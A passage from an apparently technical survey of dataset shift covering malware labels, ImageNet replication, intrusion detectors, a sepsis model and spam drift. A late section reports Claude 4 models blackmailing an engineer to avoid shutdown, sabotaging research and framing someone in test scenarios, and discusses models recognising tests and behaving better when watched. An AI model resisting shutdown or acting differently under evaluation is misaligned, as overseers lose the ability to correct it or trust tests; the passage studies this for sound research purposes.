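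Wrong labels also do more damage when they are concentrated on certain kinds of input. *LAMDA* reports that even a small share of wrong labels can substantially lower accuracy in identifying malware families when the chance of a wrong label depends on an app's features, and that evenly spread errors are less harmful. Early scanner counts produce concentrated errors, because they mostly mislabel new malware.

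Waiting before labelling a file reduces the problem. *EMBER2024* (2025) queried VirusTotal again at least 90 days after a file's first submission and labelled the file by its latest scan. VirusTotal does not regularly rescan files on its own, so the latest scan may still be an early one. The delay also means that the newest training cases are always about three months old, which is a drawback if malware changes quickly.

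Another option is to use different labellers. *AndroTruth* (2025) takes its labels from technical reports by malware analysts. It notes that rescanning Drebin, an early Android dataset, changed about 19% of the family names. Expert reports should give more dependable labels, but they cover only 8,172 apps from ten years, and analysts presumably write about the malware they find most interesting. The dataset may therefore have a more accurate p(y|x) but a less typical p(x|y).

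### Learning the source instead of the class

Benign apps are easy to find in an official store, and malicious ones are easier to find elsewhere. Arp and colleagues found that an app drawn at random from the AndroZoo archive has a probability of about 80% of coming from Google Play, whereas 70% of apps with at least ten antivirus flags come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who draws benign and malicious apps from the archive therefore gets two classes that also differ in origin.

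Suppose that 60% of apps on Google Play contain a link to Google Play, compared with 5% of apps elsewhere, and that malicious and benign apps from the same store are equally likely to contain it. If a detector's training data takes both classes from Google Play, the link doesn't help tell them apart. If the benign apps come from Google Play and the malicious ones from elsewhere, the link is 12 times as common among the benign apps, and the detector will learn to treat it as a sign of safety. When the detector is used on Google Play, 60% of the malware there will contain the link.

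Arp and colleagues tested how the source of malware affects a detector's performance, using 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from either Chinese stores or Google Play. They trained the detector on the features used by Drebin, a well-known malware detector. The trained detector's recall fell from 96.4% with the Chinese malware to 84.6% with malware from Google Play, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The address play.google.com was among the five features that most strongly indicated a benign app, although it has nothing to do with whether an app is harmful. Some of the drop in recall could be because malware on Google Play is harder to detect.

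Chow and colleagues ran a more decisive test by swapping the stores. They collected 15,000 benign and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play and as many from other stores, and trained five detectors on various combinations. These are the F1 scores of two of them:

| Training data | Test data | Drebin | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes from Google Play | Same | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Both classes from Google Play | Both classes from other stores | 0.27 | 0.26 |
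| One class from Google Play, the other from other stores | Same arrangement | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| One class from Google Play, the other from other stores | Stores swapped between classes | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The detectors scored best in the third row because they had mostly learned to recognise the store, not because malware was easier to detect there. When the stores changed places in the fourth row, the detectors made more than 20 errors for every malicious app they found.

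The second row shows a separate problem. Those detectors had no such shortcut, since both classes came from one store, but they still failed on apps from other stores because those apps were too different. Balancing the sources within each class therefore removes the shortcut but does not prepare a detector for a store missing from its training data. Chow and colleagues advise researchers who combine several stores to report results for each one separately.

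The shortcut probably also contributes to the high scores on APIGraph. Nearly all of its benign apps are available on Google Play, but 82% of its malicious apps come from VirusShare, a malware archive, and only 10% are on Google Play. In Transcendent, 95% of the benign apps and 49% of the malicious apps are on Google Play.

A difference in age between the classes creates the same kind of shortcut. If the malware in a dataset is from 2014 and the benign apps are from 2018, a detector can separate them by the Android functions that programmers used in each year. Researchers can prevent this by taking both classes from the same months, but they need reliable dates. The date inside an app's program file is easy to falsify, and Android's development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. The date of an app's first submission to VirusTotal is also unreliable. Chow and colleagues compared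 this date with the upload date for 430,000 apps on Google Play and found that, for malware from 2023, the two matched no better than random dates would have.

Even when an app's creation date is correct, the result depends on when researchers take their sample. Chow and colleagues sampled apps created between 2014 and 2018 from the AndroZoo archive as it stood in 2019, and again as it stood in 2025. The later samples contained a different mix of malware families because old malware had continued to enter the archive. Chow and colleagues recommend dating apps by when they were uploaded to the store. The dataset that Herzog and colleagues used for their study of vocabularies uses these upload dates.

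Shortcuts also arise in other areas of security. Arp and colleagues describe how an intrusion detector could learn to recognise a range of network addresses if most of the attacks in its data came from one region. In a dataset of vulnerable code, they found that certain buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one of the two classes.

### How often researchers report the problem

*Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI* (Kanchi, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 papers that had each developed at least one security classifier. Of these, 32 reported a data problem that had hurt performance. The most common was limited or biased training data, reported in 20 papers, followed by drift in 14 and deliberately altered inputs in six. Of those 20, ten reported too few cases of some class, nine reported that kinds of attack were missing within a class, eight reported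 too few cases overall, and three reported too many features for the amount of data. A paper could be counted in more than one category.

These figures include only what researchers noticed and disclosed. Arp and colleagues instead had reviewers check 30 leading security papers for problems, and the reviewers found at least some sampling bias in 90% of them. The two reviews covered different papers and used different definitions, but the gap suggests that many researchers overlook biased collection or do not report it.

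Kanchi and colleagues tested whether artificial data could fill gaps in the training data for seven security tasks. It improved performance by up to 32.6% in one task with fewer than 200 training cases. Most of the methods brought no improvement in three tasks where the classes overlapped, the labels were noisy or most features were empty. A program that generates new cases from mislabelled ones has no independent way to detect the wrong labels.

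### Remaking the ImageNet test set

Human decisions can change a dataset even when people try to keep everything the same. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. Its creators searched sites such as Flickr for pictures of each class, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out those that showed the right object. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated this procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 images. They searched Flickr for photographs from a similar period and gave workers nearly the same task and instructions.

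Every classifier tested did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 test images, chance could not explain drops this large.

Classifiers ranked almost the same on the new images as on the old test set, and each additional point of accuracy on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If years of competition had tuned classifiers to the particular images in the old set, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, and recent progress should have looked smaller on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they suspected that the annotation step was the cause.

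They could test this because they had recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it. They assembled three test sets from the same pool of candidates and checked each by hand to remove wrong labels.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
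| At random from images that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Changing the rule for choosing among correctly labelled images changed accuracy by about 14 points, as large as the difference between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks in the study. All three sets had correct labels and the same number of images in each class, so the rule changed p(x|y) by determining how typical a photograph had to be to represent its class.

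### Why matching the workers' agreement did not work

In the first row of the table, accuracy fell by almost 12 points even though Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old ones on selection frequency. Their method resembles purposive sampling. Chasalow and Levy (2021) explain in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that this approach assumes a sample that matches the population on known characteristics will also match it on others. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the new images did not match the old ones even on selection frequency, because Recht and colleagues had estimated it from only about ten workers per image.

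An invented example shows how the error arises. Suppose people select clear images 90% of the time and doubtful ones 60% of the time. With ten workers per image, a clear image has a 74% chance of getting nine or ten votes, and a doubtful one has a 5% chance. If half of the original images are clear, only 6% of those with nine or more votes are doubtful. But the new candidates come straight from a search engine, and perhaps only a tenth of them are clear. In that pool, 36% of the images with nine or more votes are doubtful ones that got those votes by chance, so the new group is harder even though it met the same vote threshold.

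Engstrom and colleagues showed the images to 40 new workers each. In the original study, the average selection frequency had been 71% for the old images and 73% for the new. In the repeat, it was 85.2% for the old and 80.7% for the new, so the new images were less clear. Adjusting for the new measurements reduced the loss in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Estimates from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, and a statistical model that allowed for this reduced the loss to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. A different correction reduced it to 4.6 points.

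The second group of workers differed from the first, partly because Engstrom and colleagues had screened them for reliability. But the original data contain the same error. When they repeated the matching with votes from five workers per image instead of ten, the loss in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts. The choice of statistical model affects the exact size of the remaining loss, but not the finding that noisy votes caused a large part of the total loss.

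Under this reanalysis, classifiers are still very sensitive to how people select images, but most of the 11.7-point loss now seems to come from an identifiable error in measuring agreement. Only the remainder needs to be explained by other differences between the two sets of images or by classifiers tuned to the old set.

The repeat also shows how much the choice of workers can matter. Both studies asked workers the same question about the original ImageNet images, but average agreement was 71% in one and about 85% in the other. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to changes such as the screening of workers and the mix of images shown together. They cite an earlier study in which screening cut the share of inattentive workers from 33% to less than 1%. A rule such as "keep images that at least 70% of workers select" can therefore admit different photographs depending on who labels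 them.

Dataset creators can limit the damage by storing the individual judgements along with the final label. Because Recht and colleagues had kept the workers' votes, Engstrom and colleagues could confirm that the error was in the original data and did not come from their own changes in procedure. The Google Play dataset used by Herzog and colleagues records how many scanners flagged each app, so researchers who disagree with its threshold can apply another without collecting the apps again.

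## Moving a system to a new setting or use

Even a carefully collected and correctly labelled dataset can describe only one setting, with its own location, equipment, population and purpose. A shift occurs when someone uses the system in a different setting. For example, a hospital may buy a model that another hospital developed, or a company may give a chatbot control of an email account.

### Where biased collection ends

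In the selection formula, the training cases are a subset of the cases the model will meet, and biased collection makes that subset unrepresentative. After a move to a new setting, the training cases come from a different population, so there may be no selection probability to estimate. Distinguishing such a move from biased collection requires knowing which population the developers meant the data to represent.

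The photographs and paintings that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate selection bias could be an example of either biased collection or a change of setting. If a company promises an app that names the objects in any picture but collects only photographs, its data misrepresent the intended population, so the collection is biased. If the company promises an app for photographs and a museum uses it on paintings, the data were right for their purpose and the museum has changed the setting. The model and its errors are the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues do not need the distinction because they define this kind of selection bias as any change in p(x) that leaves p(y|x) the same, which is also the definition of covariate shift.

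The two cases differ in what the original test score means and who should have checked. In the first case, the score never applied to the intended users, and the company could have discovered this before release by comparing the data it collected with what it had promised. In the second, the score is still correct for photographs, but only the museum knows about the new use, so the museum has to test the app on paintings.

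### When the mix of groups changes

A setting can also change without anyone moving the system. In his chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Storkey describes "source component shift", which he thinks may be the most common form of dataset shift. The data come from several groups, each with its own characteristics, and the proportions of the groups change. Storkey calls these groups sources, but they are parts of the data, not sources of shift in the sense of events that cause it. With k for the group,

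p(x,y) = Σ_k p(k) p(x,y|k).

In the simplest version, every p(x,y|k) stays the same and only the shares p(k) change. One of Storkey's examples is a university network whose traffic varies over the year because different groups of students come and go. The figures below are invented.

| Part of the network | Detector's accuracy | Share of traffic in term | Share in summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff offices | 98% | 30% | 40% |
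| Halls of residence | 95% | 60% | 10% |
| Research laboratories | 80% | 10% | 50% |
| Whole network | – | 94.4% accuracy | 88.7% accuracy |

Accuracy on the whole network falls by 5.7 points, although the detector is as accurate as before on every part. An engineer who had measured accuracy separately for each part could have predicted the summer figure, and would know that the laboratories need better detection all year. With only the totals, the engineer might suspect a new kind of attack.

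The groups matter most when the features do not reveal them. Suppose a large overnight transfer from a hall of residence usually means stolen data, while one from a laboratory is usually routine work. If the features do not identify which part of the network a transfer came from, the group is an omitted variable, and p(y|x) changes with the season. With that information, the detector can learn a separate rule for each part. Storkey likewise observes that modelling the shift is less important when the groups are easier to distinguish.

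In other versions, the groups are harder to separate. A detector might receive hourly totals for the whole network, so each record combines data from all the groups. Storkey calls this mixing component shift. In factor component shift, several influences act on every case, and their strengths change.

Storkey separates all of these from selection bias on causal grounds. When students leave for the summer, the causes of the traffic change, whereas under selection bias only the way of sampling the traffic changes. He shows that one can rewrite selection bias as component shift by treating cases with the same chance of selection as one group, but he considers the result unnatural.

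Storkey also proposes a correction for regression problems in which the training data mix two groups and only one appears in deployment. The method uses the training data and the unlabelled deployment inputs to estimate how likely each training case is to belong to each group, and fits a separate curve to each group. A case that probably belongs to the absent group then has little influence on the curve used for prediction. Storkey warns that the method may do worse than an ordinary model when there is no shift, partly because it has to estimate how many clusters of inputs each group contains.

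### Intrusion detectors on another network

Each network is to some extent a new setting for a learned system. Networks differ in their users, layout and internet provider, so the same attack will probably have different effects and leave different traffic on each (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025, *Network Intrusion Datasets*). Behaviour that is anomalous on one network can also be benign on another, so the correct label can change as well as the input.

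Most researchers nevertheless train and test a detector on a single dataset. According to Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, such a test establishes only that the detector works on that network against those attacks. Three studies from 2026 went further and tested detectors on a second dataset without retraining them:

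- Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, used CIC-IDS2017, the collection from which Pekar and Jozsa built their partial flows, and its successor CIC-IDS2018. The two contain similar attacks on differently arranged networks.
- Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, used UNSW-NB15, a general benchmark, and ToN-IoT, which contains traffic from internet-connected devices.
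- Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four very small models on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of industrial devices. They tested them on Gotham 2025, which covers 104 devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from an industrial control testbed.

All the scores below are for separating attacks from benign traffic.

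| Training data → new test data | Model | Score on the training dataset | Score on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 → CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | F1 0.997 (random split), 0.519 (unseen attack campaigns) | F1 0.776 |
| CIC-IDS2018 → CIC-IDS2017 | Random forest | F1 0.767 (unseen attack campaigns) | F1 0.459 |
| UNSW-NB15 → ToN-IoT | Random forest | 95.1% accuracy | 38.1% accuracy |
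| ToN-IoT → UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 99.8% accuracy | 39.5% accuracy |
| Edge-IIoTset → Gotham 2025 | Four small models | F1 0.97 | F1 0.18–0.28 |
| Edge-IIoTset → WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | Four small models | F1 0.97 | F1 0.09–0.13 |

A near-perfect score on the original network can be misleading, so the failure of every such detector on another network may not be due only to the move. The two scores in the first row for CIC-IDS2017 show this. A single attack campaign produces many similar flows, and a random split puts some in the training data and others in the test data. When Campos kept each campaign whole and tested on campaigns absent from training, the forest's score fell to 0.519 on the same dataset.

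A fairer comparison keeps the test data the same and changes only the training data. On CIC-IDS2018, a forest trained on the 2017 data scored 0.776, while one trained on other campaigns from 2018 scored 0.767. On CIC-IDS2017, the corresponding scores were 0.459 and 0.519. An unseen network therefore lowered the forest's scores little more than an unseen campaign did. XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, lost much more, scoring 0.381 instead of 0.580 on the 2018 data and 0.274 instead of 0.596 on the 2017 data.

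Campos concludes that the detectors transfer poorly. The low scores justify that conclusion, but the forest's results give little reason to blame the change of network. The comparison is also rough, because the scores on unseen campaigns are the best of four settings and the tests across datasets used only the labels common to both.

Wrong labels and badly built flows matter at least as much. Other researchers reprocessed the CIC-IDS2017 packets to correct both. On the corrected version, which also leaves out failed attacks, XGBoost's best score on unseen campaigns was 0.949, compared with 0.596 on the original. Errors with effects this large in either dataset could easily hide the effect of moving a detector or be mistaken for it.

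### Features, labels and blanket alarms

The comparison by Hossain and colleagues has a different weakness. Their detectors used all of a dataset's features when tested on that same dataset, but only the seven features the two datasets share when tested on the other one. Some of the drop from 95% to 38% may therefore come from losing features rather than from the change of dataset. Testing the seven-feature detectors on their original dataset as well would have separated the two effects.

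A loss of information cannot fully explain the result, because it would only reduce a detector to chance, and these detectors did worse than chance. The published precision and recall imply that the forest trained on ToN-IoT raised an alarm for 53% of the attacks in UNSW-NB15 and 84% of the benign records. The forest trained on UNSW-NB15 raised an alarm for 38% of the attacks in ToN-IoT and 62% of the benign records. The patterns each forest had learned to treat as signs of an attack were more common in benign traffic on the other network. A real difference between the networks could cause this, but so could the preparation of the data. Hossain and colleagues replaced the names of protocols and services with numbers, and if they numbered each dataset separately, the same number could stand for different protocols in the two datasets.

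The paper's abstract reports accuracy below 40% across datasets, but logistic regression trained on UNSW-NB15 reached 77.8% on ToN-IoT. That higher score is not evidence of success, because the model flagged almost everything and attacks make up about 78% of the ToN-IoT records. A program that always raised an alarm would have scored about the same.

Hakim and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal features by reducing all three datasets to the same 16 yes-or-no features. These describe the protocol, four connection flags and broad categories of port, the number that identifies a service on a computer. The models scored 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset with only these features, so having fewer features cannot explain the drop.

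Categories had replaced exact port numbers in the input data because earlier detectors had used particular ports as shortcuts. The models then relied on the categories. The decision tree depended most on whether a record had no destination port, which was true of 40.5% of the attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset but 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021. A rule based on that input could detect few of the attacks on the other two networks.

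Other differences remain, particularly for WUSTL-IIoT-2021. Its records are flows, whereas those in Edge-IIoTset are packets. It also has no connection flags, so Hakim and colleagues filled the four inputs for those flags with zeros. They merged each dataset's attack categories into one label, so that label covers different attacks in each dataset.

The frequency of attacks also affects the scores. On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, the decision tree had an F1 score of 0.530 on a sample with extra attacks and 0.134 at the natural rate of 7.3%. It found 97.6% of attacks in both cases because it flagged about 99% of all traffic. Flagging all traffic would score 0.136 at the natural rate, and none of the four models did better than that on this network. On Gotham, where flagging all traffic would score 0.19, the best model reached 0.275. Some of what it had learned carried over, but it still flagged about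 a third of benign traffic.

Together, these tests are good evidence that a high score on one dataset does not predict performance on another, but they give only a poor estimate of how much accuracy a detector loses purely because the network is different. Goldschmidt and Chudá surveyed 89 public datasets and found that most contain simulated laboratory traffic, which tends to oversimplify real conditions. Moving a detector between two testbeds may therefore be easier or harder than moving it between two working networks.

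### Using data from the new network

Training on labelled examples from the new network sometimes helps. Hakim and colleagues added 14,805 records from Gotham to the decision tree's training data, which raised its F1 score from 0.170 to 0.638, though smaller amounts had not improved it. One neural network reached 0.585 after further training on 2,961 records but fell to 0.429 with more records, and another did not improve. The tree learned from its old data and the new records together, while the neural networks trained further on the new records alone, so the experiment does not establish which type of model adapts best.

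An organisation often has plenty of benign traffic but few labelled attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest borrowing attacks from other networks, and in their experiments on six datasets, adding these to the training data greatly improved the detection of similar attacks. But this has the same weakness as taking benign apps from one store and malware from another, since a detector can score well by recognising which network the traffic came from. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that mixing networks is risky, partly because their flow records may be made in different ways. A safer test would include benign traffic from the networks that supplied the attacks.

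### A sepsis model in other hospitals

The best-known case in medicine is a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three US health organisations between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

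They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan the value was 0.63. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

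Much of the gap may come from how the model was tested rather than from the change of hospital. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. The higher figure includes credit for recognising sepsis that has already started, so the lower figure is the relevant one for a doctor who wants a warning in advance.

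In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) examined the timing of predictions more closely, again in Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they included predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they included only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they included only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have drawn much of its information from the tests and treatments that doctors order once they suspect sepsis. Such a model depends on the habits of the staff, which differ between hospitals, as well as on the condition of the patients.

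The performance of Epic's sepsis model varies from one hospital to another. Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in one US network and found AUCs between 0.55 and 0.73, with lower values at hospitals where sepsis and other serious illnesses were more common. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model, including its definition of when sepsis begins, and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

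Rockenschaub and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of a move in *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction Models in the ICU*. They prepared four collections of intensive-care records from the United States and Europe in the same way, then trained models on some and tested them on others. The sepsis models had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.82 on data from the collections they were trained on. Across the three outcomes studied (death, kidney injury and sepsis), the AUC fell by as much as 0.2 when models were tested on a new collection. Training on several collections reduced the loss, but methods designed to improve generalisation brought no noticeable further benefit. A hospital choosing between products may therefore learn more from where the training data came from than from which method was used, although only a test on its own patients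 will give it a reliable estimate of performance.

### Language models that act instead of advise

A language model enters a new setting when it is used to act through software tools rather than only answer questions. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to safety training that consisted mostly of conversations without tools, which had been sufficient for chatbots but not for agents.

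Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on various kinds of text, then measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI more often explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
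| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations contained no tools, and the AI in them had no decision of its own to make. Training on them nevertheless matched the result of 28 times as much training on dilemmas that closely resembled the test. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, while training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on such separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had also trained on test-like dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from the test.

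Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than showing examples of it. The evidence is consistent with this, but the advice conversations differed from the test-like dilemmas in more than their subject. An AI had rewritten each answer in the advice conversations to agree more closely with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%, so the quality of the answers mattered a great deal and advice conversations alone were not enough.

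Other kinds of training also carried over to new settings. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and such improvements survived later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations helped slightly, even though the model did not need the tools. The experiments mainly used small and medium-sized Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why several of the methods work.

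### When the model can recognise a test

All these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This assumption can fail if the model detects signs of a test, such as an obviously invented scenario, and behaves better as a result.

A model that identifies an input as a likely test does not necessarily behave differently as a result. But the test and the deployment may then be different settings for the model, even if testers copy every other detail of real use.

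The arithmetic is the same as for the university network, with two groups of cases: those the model classifies as likely tests and those it does not. In this invented example, a model never misbehaves in the first group but misbehaves in 10% of the second. If it classifies 95% of test cases as likely tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%. If it classifies only 20% of real tasks that way, the rate in use will be 0.8 × 10% = 8%, sixteen times as high.

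Testers could compare the two groups directly, but only about 50 of 1,000 test cases would be in the group without suspicion. If the true rate of misbehaviour in that group were 10%, they would expect five instances and could easily see two or eight. Making the tests harder to distinguish from real work would enlarge the group faster than running more tests of the same kind.

Developers can also monitor the model in use, typically by having another AI review its actions and written reasoning. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

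### Predictions that change the setting

A system can change its own setting when people act on its predictions. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this effect and replaced the single fixed distribution with D(θ), the distribution of inputs and labels that results from using a model with parameters θ. Each new model can therefore produce its own shift.

Lending is one of their examples. A lender charges more interest to people whom its model considers risky, and the higher payments make them more likely to default. Suppose that, in a certain group, 10% of borrowers would default at the basic rate of interest, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.3 points to the true risk:

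true risk = 0.10 + 0.3 × predicted risk.

A model trained on loans at the basic interest rate predicts that 10% of borrowers will default. The lender raises its rate accordingly, and 13% default. A model retrained on the new data predicts 13%, the lender raises its rate again, and 13.9% default. Another round of retraining brings defaults to 14.2%. The prediction and the default rate eventually settle at the same value, 0.10/0.7, or 14.3%. Anyone comparing the first data with the last would see that p(y|x) had changed, and might look for the cause in the economy instead of in the model.

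Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because retraining on the data the model produces gives the same model. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the distribution moves for a given change in the parameters, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least curvature of the loss. With half the squared error as the loss, the lending example has ε = 0.3 and β = γ = 1, so retraining converges. If each point of predicted risk added more than one point to the true risk, every round of retraining would raise the prediction, until the model predicted that everyone in the group would default.

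A stable model is not necessarily the best one. At the stable point, the average squared error is 0.143 × 0.857, or about 0.12. A model that predicted no risk would keep interest at the basic rate and defaults at 10%, for an average squared error of 0.10. It would underestimate the risk, but its error would be smaller and fewer borrowers would default. Retraining cannot produce this model, because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how the next model will change them. To find it, the lender would have to learn how borrowers respond to different interest rates, for instance by varying the rate at random for similar applicants.

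## When the examples of a class change: drift in p(x|y)

In the lending example, borrowers' behaviour changed because a lender acted on its own model. The members of a class can also change for reasons unrelated to the model, while the system is used in the same setting and the class keeps its meaning. This is class-conditional drift, a change in p(x|y). *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) gives the standard example, in which the statistical properties of spam change though people may still agree on what an unwanted message is.

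### Three ways for spam to change

Spam also provides examples of two changes that are easy to confuse with class-conditional drift.

The share of email that is spam can change, which is prior shift. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes a month of one person's email in which the daily share ranged from 32% to 90%. Worldwide, spam made up 44.99% of all email in 2025, according to Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025*. A filter that assumes a fixed share will be wrong about that share on most days, even if spam still looks like the messages it learned from.

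The content of spam can change, which is class-conditional drift. Fawcett gives the example of the "Nigerian money" scam, in which the sender asks for help moving funds out of a Nigerian bank account. Before the scam spread, the words "nigeria" and "assistance" were not strong signs of spam. In one archive of spam from 2002, both words became much more common in the same week.

The definition of spam can change too. Google removes web pages it considers spam from its search results or ranks them lower. In March 2024, Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) added to its definition of spam expired web domains bought and reused mainly to improve a search ranking. In April 2026, Google's *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026) added sites that interfere with the browser's back button. The next month, Gizmodo reported that the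 written definition now covered attempts to manipulate Google's AI-generated answers. *Incremental personalized E-mail spam filter using novel TFDCR feature selection* (2019) notes that what an individual email user regards as spam also often changes with their job and interests.

A new definition of spam also changes p(x|y), because the spam class gains members it did not have before. Comparing this year's spam with last year's therefore cannot distinguish a new definition from class-conditional drift. A better test is to have people relabel some old items under the current rules. If the labels change, the definition has changed, and the old items are still useful once relabelled. After class-conditional drift, the old labels are still correct, but the items no longer resemble current ones.

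### When drift changes the right answer

Dividing Bayes' rule for one class by Bayes' rule for the other gives

p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x) = [p(x|y=1) / p(x|y=0)] × [p(y=1) / p(y=0)].

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common an input is in one class than in the other. If p(y) stays the same, p(y|x) changes for exactly those inputs whose likelihood ratio changes.

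Suppose half of all email is spam, and a certain word occurs in 0.1% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate messages. A message containing the word is then spam with probability 50%. During a scam campaign, the word appears in 5% of spam, which makes it 50 times as common there as in legitimate messages, and the probability rises to 98%. A filter trained before the campaign still treats the word as neutral, while one trained during the campaign overestimates the probability of spam after the campaign ends.

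If the probability of each input changes by the same factor in both classes, p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose the share of messages sent from a phone rises from 20% to 60% in both spam and legitimate email, and within each class the choice of device is independent of the rest of the message. Every phone message becomes three times as probable in both classes and every other message half as probable, so the likelihood ratios don't change and the filter's old answers are still right.

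A change in p(x|y) can also be a side effect of another change, as it was after the smoking ban. In an example from Webb and colleagues, a company sells two products in equal numbers, and 10% of each are defective. It then halves the defect rate of one product. That product's share of all defective items falls from a half to a third, so p(x|y) has changed. But the input (which product it is) influences the label (whether it is defective), so the company changed p(y|x), and the change in p(x|y) followed from that.

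### Two families of malware

The detector from the alarm example finds 90% of malicious items, and 66.7% of its alarms are correct. Suppose the malware belongs to two families. The detector catches 95% of family A, which makes up 90% of the malware, and 45% of family B, which makes up the other 10%. Overall recall is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, as before. The table adds two later situations, in which 10% of all items are still malicious and benign items still set off alarms at the same rate.

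| Situation | Share of malware: A, B | Catch rate: A, B | Recall | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90%, 10% | 95%, 45% | 0.90 | 0.667 |
| Family B spreads | 20%, 80% | 95%, 45% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Family A changes | 90%, 10% | 56%, 45% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

When family B spreads, p(x|malicious) changes because it is an average over the families, even though the programs within each family look the same as before. This is source component shift within a single class. When family A changes, its programs look different but the mix of families stays the same. The totals are the same in both cases.

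Drift in p(x|y) can also look like prior shift to someone who sees only the totals. In both later situations, the share of items that set off an alarm falls from 13.5% to 10%. An operator who assumed that only p(y) had changed would infer that malicious items had declined from 10% to 5.9% of all items. Checking the alarms would hardly reveal the mistake, since the operator would expect 53% of them to be correct and would find 55%. The detector would be missing 450 of every 1,000 malicious items, up from 100.

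The remedies differ because the old training data are still accurate if family B has spread, but misleading if family A has changed. If B has spread, the developers can keep every old example and give B's examples a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8 and A's a weight of 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. That helps if the detector did badly on B because it had learned from so few examples. If B looks benign in the recorded features, the developers need new features instead. If A has changed, reweighting cannot help, since the old examples of A describe programs that attackers no longer use, and the developers need new, labelled ones. The developers can tell the two cases apart by measuring recall separately for each family, provided that someone has identified the families in a recent sample, including the malware that the detector missed.

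### New technology and new families

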